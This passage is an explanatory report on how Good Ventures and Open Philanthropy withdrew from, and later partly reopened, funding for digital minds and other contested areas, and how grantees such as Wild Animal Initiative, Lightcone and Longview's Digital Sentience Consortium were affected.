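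Moskovitz was therefore probably right that an endowment would not have shielded him. But these cases are poor guides to how much blame funding digital minds would bring. Boudin was an elected official in an angry local fight over crime, and Bankman-Fried was guilty of an enormous fraud. A paper on whether language models can suffer has no comparable victims or opponents. The FTX example is also a problem for Moskovitz's policy. If outsiders blame him for whatever the movement does, he gains little by refusing to fund digital minds work himself while hoping that another funder in the movement will.

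Habryka agreed that Good Ventures would still get the blame for an endowment's grants. He disliked adding layers between a donor and a project to hide their association, because he thought doing so destroyed trust. He still supported an endowment because it would create a funder with its own judgement. He had argued for one many times but believed it was now too late. Moskovitz was more open to the idea and thought he might return to it in some years if finding enough other donors proved impossible.

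### Whether more funders would spread the cost

Moskovitz wanted other donors to share the burden, but one commenter doubted that this would improve the movement's image, reasoning that a dominant funder can refuse to support something that would embarrass everyone, and that no one has this control when there are many funders. The commenter recalled how quickly FTX had funded projects that looked bad, and thought those projects had indirectly made effective altruism and Open Philanthropy look bad. News articles also described Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference venue in Berkeley, as an effective altruist venue, although Open Philanthropy did not fund things like it. The commenter wanted both better publicity and more diverse funding but did not expect the movement to get both.

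A project that will embarrass the whole movement is more likely to get money when there are more funders who judge independently. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of approving such a project. The chance that it gets money is 10% with one funder and about 41% (1 − 0.9^5) with five, because only one of them has to make the mistake. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

By the same arithmetic, having more funders also helps good projects that sound strange. If each funder has a 30% chance of approving such a project, a single funder will reject it 70% of the time, but five independent funders will all reject it only 17% of the time (0.7^5). More funders therefore mean more embarrassments and fewer missed opportunities. Anyone who thinks digital minds research is valuable and only slightly embarrassing should welcome more funders, while someone who thinks it could discredit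 AI safety should be more hesitant.

Five donors can divide the work of reading proposals, answering critics and worrying about mistakes, but adding donors doesn't prevent the Terminator misreading, which doesn't depend on who pays. More funders would therefore have done more to solve Moskovitz's personal problem than to solve the problem he described for the movement.

Habryka doubted that new donors working through Open Philanthropy would help even with the first problem. He expected its staff to keep Moskovitz's preferences in mind when advising other donors, since a controversial grant would still reflect on him. If a donor with more than about $200 million appeared, he thought some staff should leave and start a separate organisation. Moskovitz replied that he would like to be one important donor among several, each responsible for different areas. Another commenter found Habryka somewhat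 too pessimistic, and guessed that many think tanks had started with a single funder and gradually built their own reputations.

In the LessWrong discussion, one participant suggested that new funders support the areas that Open Philanthropy avoided. One fund might combine digital minds with wild animals, invertebrates and other causes that appeal more to the left. Another, with more right-wing appeal, would accept that the media would call it a villain. This would at least let the funders choose their reputations. The participant thought they should not have effective altruism in their names, but Lighthaven's experience suggests that journalists might associate them with it anyway.

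### Staff who could not easily ask

Reputational worries can also affect grants the donor never sees. Habryka argued this in a podcast episode that Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Elizabeth Van Nostrand released in spring 2025. As Aceso Under Glass summarises his argument, staff who could not easily consult Good Ventures recommended only what was obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen even if Moskovitz was fairly tolerant. Suppose a programme officer thinks a grant would do 1 unit of good and sees a 10% chance that the donor will object. An objection would do 15 units of harm, because it would try his patience and make later grants harder to approve. On average, recommending the grant does 0.9 units of good and 1.5 units of harm, so the officer drops it. The officer would also drop ten similar grants, although the donor would have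 been happy with nine of them.

Now suppose the officer can ask the donor first, which takes time worth 0.3 units. Asking is worthwhile because it leaves an average gain of 0.6 units. If the donor is so busy that asking takes time worth a full unit, it is no longer worthwhile either. The officer will then recommend only grants with less than about a 6% chance (1 in 16) of an objection, which is roughly what Habryka meant by "obviously" low risk. The donor's limited attention and reputational caution therefore reinforce each other, and a donor could strongly discourage recommendations without ever rejecting one.

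Digital minds research would probably suffer, since Moskovitz had publicly named it as an example of an area that carried reputational risk. In the LessWrong discussion, Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy could not fund organisations that worked on AI sentience. He would not have been surprised if this ended its support for AI Impacts, a research group that wanted to think about the subject alongside its other work. This was a prediction, and he gave no evidence that the group had lost funding. Even without such evidence, a cautious research director might leave sentience out of the next proposal.

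Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own and sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end. Muehlhauser had already answered similar complaints in a forum post, as lukeprog, on 14 November 2024. He wrote that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could not do everything and that, like most funders, they turned down the vast majority of opportunities. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that every rejection is due to fear. A group that doesn't get a grant usually can't tell whether staff thought its work was risky or just not good enough.

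Muehlhauser's other replies only partly support Habryka's case. He described the limits on right-of-centre AI policy grants as fuzzy, and a careful officer would stay well away from a fuzzy limit. But he also stressed that his team could recommend grants to other donors, which gives an officer less reason to drop a good proposal just because Moskovitz might dislike it.

The two men disagreed about how much this alternative mattered. Habryka believed that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, said this was untrue, particularly of his own team. Habryka then offered to bet on a share above 90% for 2024, after adjusting for grants that other donors would have made anyway, but conceded it could be substantially lower in AI governance. The chilling effect was probably weakest there, and stronger in fields where staff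 had no other donor to approach.

Muehlhauser also posted examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticising leading AI companies, because some people doubted that they ever did. He had to withdraw two examples because they involved journalists at a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded. Separately, he wrote that, in his own view, if anyone built superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, probably everyone would die or lose nearly all their power. Staff who write such things in public are not timid in general, but being willing to offend an AI company or sound alarming is different from being willing to risk the trust of the donor who pays for most of the grants.

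Some of the caution that Habryka attributed to Moskovitz may have come from Open Philanthropy's new leadership. Habryka dated the change to mid-2023 or early 2024, soon after Karnofsky had gone on leave and Berger had taken over. A LessWrong commenter on the episode had read through roughly four years of Open Philanthropy's grants and found that almost all of those that seemed likely to help with superintelligence came from before Karnofsky's departure. Berger had also drawn his own lesson about appearances from Wytham Abbey.

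Another commenter compared Open Philanthropy to venture capital, where investors who can't judge unusual projects hire specialists to do it for them. Because the investors choose people whose taste they like, the specialists mostly select projects that please the investors. On this theory, Open Philanthropy's staff would be cautious because of how they were chosen, not because they feared anyone's reaction, and more conversations with the donor would not help. The comparison fits digital minds badly, since the staff had wanted to explore the field and Good Ventures refused. Moskovitz also pointed out that nobody had lost their job over the changes, and that many of the staff therefore still disagreed with him.

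Habryka's mechanism remains the most convincing explanation for why caution would spread beyond the areas Moskovitz wanted to avoid. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions were having a chilling effect, and Habryka offered to message him occasionally about cases of this he noticed. This might have caught a few mistakes, but it depended on an outsider whom Open Philanthropy had largely stopped funding. Staff and applicants would have learned much more from a published list of exclusions, but publishing one would have led to the arguments about boundaries that Moskovitz was trying to escape.

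### Reputation or moral refusal

Some readers thought the podcast had misdescribed Moskovitz's motive. Yarrow Bouchard, commenting on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* in May 2025, argued that Moskovitz had cut ties with Lightcone and the rationalist community mainly because he considered some of their views and actions racist and did not want to be morally responsible for funding them, with reputation a secondary concern. Bouchard admitted to knowing little of the background and said they may have misunderstood both men.

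Bouchard also suggested that the misunderstanding kept happening because many people want to avoid a long and stressful online argument about racism, so they say only that certain behaviour will put others off and damage the community. Habryka could then reply that they cared about reputation while he cared about truth, and they would never discuss their real disagreement, which was about whether the behaviour was wrong. For the people Moskovitz stopped funding, it is also more flattering to think he is afraid for his reputation than to think he believes they did something wrong.

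Moskovitz's complaint about paying for a platform for someone he loathed supports part of Bouchard's interpretation. But under Berger's post, Moskovitz spoke of fringe opinions and did not accuse anyone of racism, so Bouchard was adding something Moskovitz had not said. Moskovitz had also volunteered concerns about the movement's brand and its appeal to other funders, which a purely moral refusal would not explain.

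The objection is stronger against Habryka's account of Lightcone than against the idea that funding digital minds research carries a reputational cost. Moskovitz had no moral complaint about the people who study AI consciousness and hoped they would find money elsewhere. In their case, the worry was how the public would see the research, which can fairly be called a concern about reputation.

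## What happened to grantees, and who replaced the money

Good Ventures had funded so little research on digital minds that its withdrawal removed almost no existing money from the field. Most of the organisations that lost grants worked on animals or belonged to the rationalist community. Their experience is still a useful guide to what happens when a small field loses its main donor. One of the donors who stepped in to fund them later funded work on digital minds too.

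### What the grantees lost

Rethink Priorities lost funding for work on invertebrates and wild animals and, by its own speculative estimate, on digital sentience. It did not disclose the amounts. The animal funding had supported publications on shrimp and farmed insects. In late 2024, the organization saw some interest from other donors for the next year or two but had no commitments beyond that, which makes it difficult to plan research hiring.

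Wild Animal Initiative, which does its own research and funds outside scientists, reported that Open Philanthropy had been giving it about $2 million a year, roughly half its budget. Its income from other sources had already fallen from $1.7 million in 2022 to $1.3 million in 2023, but it had still used its reserves to add staff. It had thought Open Philanthropy would most likely keep giving at the same level or slightly more, and would start to fund new projects in the field, such as a trial of fertility control for city rats. The field therefore lost expected growth as well as existing grants, while nearly all of the loss to digital minds work was expected growth.

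Wild Animal Initiative passed most of the cut on to outside scientists. For 2025, it planned to spend $670,000 on research grants instead of $2 million, while its total budget fell only slightly, from about $4 million to $3.78 million. Research grants were the easiest expense to cut quickly without laying off staff. Biologists who would have won those grants lost money because of Good Ventures' decision, but would not appear on a list of its former grantees.

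Lightcone began losing support before the June 2024 announcement. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* records $4.5 million over two years, or $2.25 million a year. The 2023 grants that followed came to about $1.3 million a year, excluding the exit grant, a drop of more than 40%. Lightcone then lost the rest of this support, and Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding* quotes its explanation that Good Ventures would accept no further recommendations to fund it.

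Lightcone Infrastructure asked the public for about $3 million, and a year later for another $2 million. Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows about $1.46 million raised towards the second target. Lightcone could ask the users of its well-known website and conference venue for donations, which a philosopher working on AI consciousness usually can't do.

### Whether a dominant funder owes a slow exit

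In the comments on Berger's post, a forum user called Jason asked how quickly Good Ventures would leave. Jason did not think past grants obliged a funder to keep giving. But a dominant funder's earlier grants have often helped make people dependent on it, and Jason thought it therefore owed them patience when it left, especially if its reasons had little to do with the quality of their work.

Jason compared a funder leaving a field to a mass layoff, for which American employers have to give more notice than for a single dismissal. One person who loses a job can apply to similar firms nearby, but hundreds of people laid off together with the same skills will compete for the same few vacancies. Similarly, one charity that loses a grant can approach the field's other donors, but if the main donor leaves, every charity will approach them at once. Wild Animal Initiative knew of only one other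 funder that could give $3 million or more a year and had at least some interest in its approach.

Several sources assured Wild Animal Initiative that Open Philanthropy still considered its work effective, so another year or two of grants would not have been wasted. A slow exit would be harder to justify if the donor were leaving because the work was bad, since it would fund more bad work. Even so, Moskovitz would have gone on feeling responsible for work he no longer wanted to support. A firm end date could have limited this. A strict duty to leave slowly might also make donors more reluctant to enter small fields, if they expected a first grant to commit them to several more.

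The time grantees had before their funding ended varied considerably. Open Philanthropy confirmed that it would pay the rest of Wild Animal Initiative's $6 million grant, which covered the three years to 30 June 2026. New York University's Wild Animal Welfare Program received a $200,000 "exit grant" in July 2024, according to Good Ventures' *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)*, and its support lasted until August 2025. Rethink Priorities did not say how much notice it received, and neither Good Ventures nor Berger announced a general timetable.

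Wild Animal Initiative got two more years of funding mainly because it happened to be one year into a three-year grant. Under Jason's argument, a funder must at least pay out the grants it has already promised, but that would not have helped a charity whose grant ended that summer. The award to New York University is better evidence that Open Philanthropy tried to soften the exit, because it was new funding.

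Wild Animal Initiative had two years' notice, but it chose to start cutting its spending early rather than carry on as before until 2026. Early cuts would make its reserves last longer and give it more time to find donors. If it had waited until the money ran out, it might have had to halve its spending almost at once.

Jason's argument is weaker for digital minds. Open Philanthropy had funded one research project in 2021 and had drawn few people into the field. Some researchers may have hoped for grants because its staff were interested, but a funder hardly owes anyone years of notice that it will not start a programme. An early, clear refusal would have been more useful to those researchers.

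### The Navigation Fund's rescue

The Navigation Fund, started by Jed McCaleb, was in its second year in 2024. That year it made a non-binding commitment to sustain funding through 2026 for the regular grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme could no longer support. Wild Animal Initiative expected about $1 million, enough to replace Open Philanthropy's grant for the last six months of 2026. The programme at New York University got about $200,000 a year for another year and a half. The fund also covered Rethink Priorities' work on insects.

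The commitment restored regular grants, so it did nothing for groups that had not been receiving them. Wild Animal Initiative said the commitment left out two such groups, the charity Animal Ethics and Rethink Priorities' wild animal programme, because neither had been getting money from Open Philanthropy for wild animal welfare. This seems to conflict with Rethink Priorities' own account, which listed wild animals among the areas Good Ventures had supported, although most of that money may have gone to invertebrates. A commitment on the same terms could not have helped digital minds either, since there was no regular grant to restore.

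The grant also covered less time than its dates suggest. Wild Animal Initiative calculated that $1 million would fund three months of work at its existing budget, or five months if it cut that budget by 40%. It thought the fund would more likely than not renew the grant for 2027, but probably not for 2028. In late 2025, the organization still described its funding as uncertain and was asking individual donors for help (Wild Animal Initiative, 2025).

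The Navigation Fund did not publish a list of the charities it was helping. One person in the discussion understood that at least one of them thought being named would hurt its public image. Evidently a recipient, as well as a donor like Moskovitz, could worry about how a grant would look.

### The Digital Sentience Consortium

Digital minds researchers waited almost a year for a comparable offer of funding. On 28 May 2025, Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and runs its own funds, announced the Digital Sentience Consortium with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* describes Macroscopic as a non-profit that works on AI welfare and on conflict and misuse involving AI, and puts its 2025 grants at around $30 million across all areas. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025*, the Consortium issued the first large-scale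 call for applications specifically for work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status.

The Consortium offered three kinds of support, with a deadline of 9 July 2025. The terms below come from its call for applied work and from Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* and *Career Transition Fellowships on Digital Sentience*.

| Support | Intended for | Published terms |
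|---|---|---|
| Research fellowships | People with a doctorate or similar experience, mostly in technical subjects | One to two years. Through a university, a salary of $55,000–100,000 and a research budget of 10% of salary; paid directly, $80,000–125,000 a year |
| Career transition fellowships | Students, AI researchers, civil servants, founders and others moving into the field | A living stipend that depended on duration, location and experience |
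| Grants for applied work | New organisations, new programmes at existing ones, and other projects | No fixed amount |

The research fellowships funded people rather than projects, and applicants' research plans served mainly as evidence of their promise and interest. This suited a field so short of people that even twenty fellows would have been a large addition. Freitas-Groff, who announced the scheme for Longview in *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, estimated there that only a few dozen people worked on these questions full-time.

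The call also addressed Moskovitz's request for a funder who would take on the communications work as well as the cost. Longview Philanthropy invited projects on messaging, public opinion and finding experts the public would trust. For all three kinds of support, it preferred applicants who understood how digital sentience relates to existential risk from AI. This made it more likely that grantees could explain the difference between the two subjects, though it would not stop a journalist from confusing them.

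Longview gave no total budget in its calls and did not announce how much the Consortium awarded. Freitas-Groff later estimated that about half of the money Longview gave or advised on in this area went to building the field, about 40% to research, and most of the rest to work with AI companies. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that the organization directed more than $50 million in 2025, but this covers all its work on catastrophic risks, so it is little help in estimating the Consortium's size.

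After the call closed, Longview set up a Digital Sentience Fund and looked for donors to pay for about $2.5 million of proposals that it had already vetted but the Consortium could not afford. The figure comes from Granted AI's *Digital Sentience Fund*, a grant directory's copy of Longview's description. At the rates for fellows paid directly, that amount would support 20 to 31 researchers for a year. Some of the proposals were for other kinds of work, but the shortfall was clearly large for a field with a few dozen full-time staff.

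It was also more than five times what Open Philanthropy had recommended for the Montreal project. The Consortium probably more than replaced what Good Ventures had been spending on digital minds, but it did not meet the demand that existed by 2025. A programme at Open Philanthropy could have paid for the leftover proposals with less than 1% of Good Ventures' annual giving. Someone who wanted to start a project in June 2024 also had to wait until after July 2025 for money from the Consortium.

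The partners soon changed. Longview later added a note that The Navigation Fund had transferred its part of this work to the Astera Institute, a research organisation, which would continue to develop it. The transfer did not necessarily mean less money, but applicants would have to get to know another funder.

### Whether the exit led to a healthier spread of donors

One commenter on Good Ventures' announcement found it more encouraging after reading Moskovitz's replies. The commenter thought that if Good Ventures left areas it did not fully believe in, the best projects there would probably attract donors who did. This seemed "healthy and good", but the commenter worried that some great projects would suffer in the meantime. Berger similarly argued that having more donors would protect a field against the loss of any one of them, and would make Good Ventures' own support more stable by reducing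 the time and energy it had to spend as the dominant funder.

A field's funding becomes less concentrated when its largest donor leaves, even if nobody else gives more. Suppose one donor gives $8 million and two others give $1 million each. If the first leaves, the largest share falls from 80% to 50%, but the field has lost four-fifths of its money. The exit is good for the field only if it brings in donors who would otherwise have stayed away or leads the remaining donors to give more.

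The Navigation Fund began funding wild animal welfare in direct response to Good Ventures' decision, though the field had not been one of its priorities before. Wild Animal Initiative would still depend on one donor for about half its budget in late 2026, and it regarded the new donor as less secure than Open Philanthropy. It knew how Open Philanthropy made decisions and had seen it expand carefully into new areas, but it had no such experience with a new donor. No one else had ever funded wild animal welfare on that scale. Wild Animal Initiative's programmes had also become so interconnected that losing another large grant would do more damage than before.

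Wild Animal Initiative therefore set out to raise $240,000 by the end of 2024 from people giving $10,000 or less. This was only 12% of the $2 million a year it was losing, so small donors could make the charity safer but could not replace Open Philanthropy soon. It calculated that if its revenue grew by 12% a year for five years, it could avoid layoffs but would still have to make major cuts to its research grants.

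For digital minds, it is less clear that Good Ventures' exit led other donors to give. Freitas-Groff attributed the Consortium to growing interest in the subject. Anthropic, for example, had devoted 22 of the 123 pages of its report on the Claude 4 models to whether they might be moral patients. The announcement did not mention Good Ventures. Macroscopic Ventures had also supported a New York University programme on the ethics of AI and other minds. These donors might have given as much if Good Ventures had stayed, in which case the field would have had more money and one more donor.

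The three organisations backed a single call, so applicants had only one chance of funding from them. Freitas-Groff saw "no particular reason" to be one of only a few grantmakers in the field, and had taken on the work because so few others were doing it. If the Consortium misjudged a good proposal, the applicant would have had few other funders to approach.

### Earlier attempts to find more donors

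Habryka had a more personal objection to the hope that new donors would now appear. He had spent years on projects to attract new donors, and wrote that Open Philanthropy had refused to fund these projects and repeatedly discouraged him from pursuing them. His examples were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn gave away money, and Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka had designed so that other donors could use it too. He thought Open Philanthropy was largely responsible for the field's dependence on one funder.

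A commenter was surprised by the complaint, since Tallinn was already a willing donor who could pay for these projects. In the commenter's view, if Open Philanthropy had paid, the result would have looked more like another way to distribute its own money than an independent source. Habryka answered that he had asked only for the cost of building and running the system, not for money to give away. He conceded that it was "not a crazy decision" to leave this to Tallinn. He thought the discouragement had mattered more, though he had picked it up mostly from casual conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them.

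That makes the complaint hard to check. A refusal to pay for Lightspeed doesn't show that Open Philanthropy wanted to keep other donors out, and staff may have thought it a poor use of Habryka's time. But Habryka stopped working on Lightspeed largely because Open Philanthropy had cut its support for everything at Lightcone except LessWrong. A year later, Open Philanthropy was urging the field to find more donors.

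Moskovitz replied sympathetically that he and Habryka both wanted more funders, and that he was sorry to hear Open Philanthropy "may have" dissuaded him. He agreed that they had recently lost valuable time and energy, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for it. He did not say that the discouragement had been a policy, or that he had known of it. When FTX appeared, he had felt that a wider group of donors was forming. He did not think two large funders were enough, but he saw them as a sign that more would follow. He no longer believed this after FTX collapsed.

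Others thought the blame went further. One commenter wrote that many senior effective altruists had relied on two funders and had discouraged "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The commenter had done so too and now largely regretted it. Another said that non-profits usually received just enough to cover their work. A business might spend 20–60% of its costs on sales and marketing, but a charity with a $200,000 grant for $200,000 of research had nothing left to spend on finding its next donor. The commenter suggested that 20–40% of Open Philanthropy's money might go towards finding new funding. That seems far too high for a funder already giving away hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but a small allowance for fundraising would have helped grantees who suddenly needed other donors.

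### Whether new donors should work through Open Philanthropy

Moskovitz at first took Habryka's preference for a separate organisation to mean that Habryka did not want Open Philanthropy's staff to recruit donors for Lightcone and similar groups. Habryka said he would love them to. Moskovitz did not mind whether Open Philanthropy or several separate organisations brought the donors together. He also said that Open Philanthropy already worked successfully with other donors, and that only the "weird" areas were short of alternatives.

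Open Philanthropy's results for 2024 support him on the first point. It reported that donors other than Good Ventures accounted for about 15% of the money it raised or directed that year. This would put Good Ventures' share at around 85%, below the 95% that Habryka had claimed, though without the adjustment he wanted to make. Much of the success came from a $104 million fund against lead poisoning, whose backers included the Gates Foundation. Protecting children from lead is a conventional cause, so the fund is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy could have attracted donors for digital minds.

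Donors who work through an adviser also have to consider what happens to the money they replace. If a new donor pays for a grant that Good Ventures would have made, Good Ventures can spend that money on something else, which the new donor has in effect funded instead. Open Philanthropy said it did not yet have clear principles for handling this, beyond telling donors about the risk. The problem hardly arose for digital minds while Good Ventures refused to fund the field, because there were no Good Ventures grants for a new donor to replace. Habryka's worry was more relevant there, since Moskovitz had said publicly why such work made him uneasy.

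By September 2025, the main known replacement funding had come from outside Open Philanthropy. The Navigation Fund had made its own commitments to the animal groups, and Longview hosted the Consortium. This was close to what Habryka had recommended, though there is no sign that the donors were following his advice. Open Philanthropy may also have helped in ways its public database would not show. Moskovitz wrote in June 2024 that Berger's team was already talking to possible donors for the dropped areas.

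## The change of policy in October 2025 and funding since

Good Ventures reversed its position on digital minds a little over fifteen months after the withdrawal. On 1 October 2025, Berger wrote in an EA Forum comment that Good Ventures was "now open to supporting work that Open Phil recommends" on digital minds and AI moral patienthood. Open Philanthropy was still deciding where this work should fit among its programmes and whether to hold a public call for applications. Berger promised to update people in the field once it had decided.

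Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants and "a couple other smaller areas", such as macrostrategy and futurism (broad research on humanity's long-run future). It would judge these case by case for now. Berger did not set that condition for digital minds, but he didn't mention a budget, and his staff would still have to recommend any proposal.

Berger gave no reason for the change. He did not consider it "a huge update" in practice, because Open Philanthropy was working more with other donors and expected to find money for the best proposals whether or not they suited Good Ventures. This probably understates the change's importance for digital minds. Other donors were evidently not covering everything, since Longview had about $2.5 million of vetted proposals in the field that its 2025 consortium could not afford.

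The announcement was also easy to miss because it came in a comment, whereas Good Ventures had announced its withdrawal in a published statement. Twelve days after the comment, a forum user reposted it because they thought some people hadn't seen it. A researcher who had given up on Open Philanthropy in 2024 could well have still believed that the field was excluded from funding.

### The other dropped areas

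Berger did not mention wild animals or farmed invertebrates, the two areas where grantees had reported the largest losses. "A couple" could include an area he didn't name, but he would have had little reason to leave out a change that mattered so much to these groups. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026), formerly Open Philanthropy, offered about $7 million for technology to reduce the suffering of fish during capture and slaughter. No one had listed fish among the dropped areas, so the offer is little evidence of a change in policy on shrimp or insects. Good Ventures probably still did not fund work on wild animals or farmed invertebrates through 2026, though there is no public confirmation of this.

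It is also unclear how far Good Ventures used its new freedom in AI policy. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a job advertisement for its work on global catastrophic risks, sought someone to build "durable cross-partisan support for AI governance". But Muehlhauser had said in 2024 that Open Philanthropy already funded bipartisan work, so this is not evidence of new grants to the right. The advertisement also listed macrostrategy research among one team's tasks, which shows interest in the subject, but Coefficient Giving's own staff would do the research rather than grantees.

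| Area | Good Ventures' position in October 2025 | What followed, up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Open to recommendations | No announced grant or open call |
| Right-of-centre AI policy | Case by case | Recruitment for cross-partisan work; no clear evidence of new grants to the right |
| Macrostrategy and futurism | Case by case | Recruitment for in-house research |
| Wild animals | Not mentioned | No announced reopening |
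| Farmed invertebrates | Not mentioned | No announced reopening |
| Parts of the rationalist community | Not mentioned | No announced reopening; Lightcone again asked the public for money |
| Community-building aimed at minors, gene editing | Not mentioned | Nothing known |

### Digital minds at Coefficient Giving

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had changed its name to reflect its growing work with several donors. The organisation had directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50% from 2024, and Good Ventures was eager to give even faster. He wanted to keep betting on neglected and "sometimes weird" topics, but did not mention digital minds.

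No grant, open call or job devoted to digital minds has turned up in Coefficient Giving's announcements, though it may have made small grants without announcing them. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its president, Emily Oehlsen, puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $351 million in 2025 and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. The smallest individual grant she describes is $10 million. Another project the size of the Montreal one would be less than 0.05% of the 2026 total and would be unlikely to appear there, but a programme worth tens of millions would be more likely to be mentioned.

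Berger's question of where the work should fit may have been hard to answer. The most natural place seems to be the fund described in Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, which pays for academic research, fellowships and field-building outside the main AI and biosecurity funds. But Coefficient Giving defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could severely harm humans, while much of the research on digital minds concerns harm to AI systems. Similarly, Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's 2026 search for people to found AI safety organisations, automatically filters out proposals that don't directly concern catastrophic risks from AI, according to the funder's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Someone who wanted to found an institute for AI welfare would have to present it as a safety project or seek funding elsewhere.

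Coefficient Giving was looking for new areas when Berger wrote his comment, or soon afterwards. Its *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, an advertisement with a deadline in November 2025, listed possible projects for a new chief of staff, including leading the search for the division's "next area of expansion" and perhaps building a team for it. The advertisement named no candidate areas, though digital minds would have been an obvious one. The open calls that Coefficient Giving announced on the EA Forum in the summer of 2026 included one for $10–30 million on how advanced AI will affect global health and wellbeing, but none for digital minds.

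The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had worked on whether AI systems are moral patients, left its staff during 2025. The Digital Minds Newsletter notes that Carlsmith went to Anthropic. Berger wrote that rebuilding a team for AI research might be a priority in 2026.

The lack of an open call doesn't mean that Coefficient Giving was refusing to fund the field, because it usually finds grants through its own research rather than through applications, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 overview of funders. Its staff therefore need time to look for them. Oehlsen wrote that staff time was the main limit on the organisation's impact. According to the 2026 job advertisement, each grantmaker on the catastrophic risks team directed an average of more than $10 million a year, or over $830,000 a month. A grantmaker who spent a month on a grant the size of the Montreal project would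 direct little more than half the usual amount, and would also have to learn an unfamiliar field.

If this is what happened, the limit in 2026 was the staff's attention rather than the donors'. In 2024 Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore digital minds, but Good Ventures had refused. By 2026 Good Ventures was willing, but the staff were trying to grant $1 billion quickly. This is a guess, and Coefficient Giving may instead have looked at the field and found nothing it wanted to support.

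Some of Coefficient Giving's money may have reached the field indirectly. In 2019 it made its first grant to what became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a newsletter on digital minds, reported that by early 2026 MATS was among several programmes with fellowships or mentoring related to digital sentience. But there is no indication that Coefficient Giving gave MATS any money for that purpose.

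### Longview's 2026 call

People seeking digital minds funding in 2026 therefore still depended heavily on Longview. Longview opened a second round that summer, with a deadline of 24 July. It offered the same three kinds of support as the 2025 consortium, but this time gave an expected range for the applied grants, $50,000 to $2 million. A $2 million grant would be more than four times the Montreal total. The top rate for research fellows paid directly rose from $125,000 to $150,000 a year, and Longview now welcomed people trained in law, medicine and applied social science as well as technical subjects. It did not name the donors behind the round.

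*New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (zdgroff, 2026) explained that much of what Longview wanted was the same as the year before. One change was a stronger interest in valence, the quality that makes an experience good or bad for the one who has it. A system might be conscious without minding anything that happens to it, and it would then be much less clear how anyone could harm it. Researchers had spent far more effort on whether AI systems are conscious than on what would make their experiences pleasant or unpleasant.

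Another priority was introspection, the ability of an AI system to report accurately on its own internal states. Muehlhauser had argued in 2017 that a system might talk exactly like a conscious being without being one. Experiments can test whether a model's reports about itself track anything measurable inside it, though they can't settle whether it is conscious. If the reports don't track anything measurable, the model's claims to be happy or distressed are very weak evidence.

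AI agents were acting more independently than a year earlier, so Longview Philanthropy wanted to know how agents' interactions with each other and with people might affect the agents' interests. It had become relatively more interested in how society should respond if AI systems have moral status, or if people merely come to believe that they do. Longview suggested studying outside auditors, citizens' assemblies and commitments that take effect only if certain evidence appears. It also invited proposals to bring religious scholars into the field, and said it was less likely to fund philosophy of mind with no bearing on how society should respond.

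The call shows some of the caution that Moskovitz had wanted from a funder. Longview preferred open-minded research to advocacy. It warned that people might ignore good evidence that AI systems have experiences, or might feel so sorry for the systems that they block safety measures. Advice on public messaging could reduce the second danger, which is a more serious problem for AI safety than the Terminator misreading, because people who think that shutting down a model is killing it may actively oppose safety researchers, while people who confuse the two subjects may ignore them.

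A commenter on *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* declined to endorse Longview's Digital Sentience Fund, which was for donors giving over $100,000, though they held this view weakly. They cared mainly about which minds will exist in enormous numbers if humanity spreads through space. They feared that general field-building would recruit people to study whether today's AI systems are conscious, and that Longview would not be able to steer these researchers towards the question about future minds later.

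The fund's manager replied that the goal was a good long-term future, and that empirical research and field-building were among the best ways to reach it. Another participant argued that a political decision would largely determine which minds people build, so the field needed to build a good reputation and relationships with the people involved beforehand. This seems right, because a government is unlikely to take advice about minds in the distant future from researchers who have nothing useful to tell it about present ones. But the critic's worry remains, because a field can easily become absorbed in the questions that are easiest to publish on.

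### Why Good Ventures may have changed its mind

Moskovitz and Tuna do not seem to have explained the new policy in public. Every reopened area that Berger named concerned AI or the long-run future, and none concerned animals. A good explanation should account for both this pattern and the dates.

One possibility is that digital minds had become less embarrassing to fund. The subject had certainly become more respectable, and by 2025 people outside philosophy and effective altruism took it seriously. In May 2025 Anthropic published a long discussion of the welfare of its Claude 4 models. The Digital Minds Newsletter's review of 2025 also records that the company employed Kyle Fish as an AI welfare researcher, and that it arranged an outside welfare assessment by Eleos AI Research and gave models a way to end distressing conversations. Google researchers organised a conference on AI consciousness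 three years after the company had fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed that one of its chatbots was sentient.

But the subject had also attracted more opposition. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in 2025 that there was "zero evidence" of conscious AI and that developers should avoid creating the illusion of it. Robert Long, a researcher on AI welfare, objected that the research Suleyman cited had found no obvious technical barrier to building conscious systems soon. Newspapers were reporting on users who developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, sometimes including the belief that the chatbot was conscious or divine. By late 2025, a critic who might have called digital minds research silly in 2024 could claim that it encouraged a dangerous delusion.

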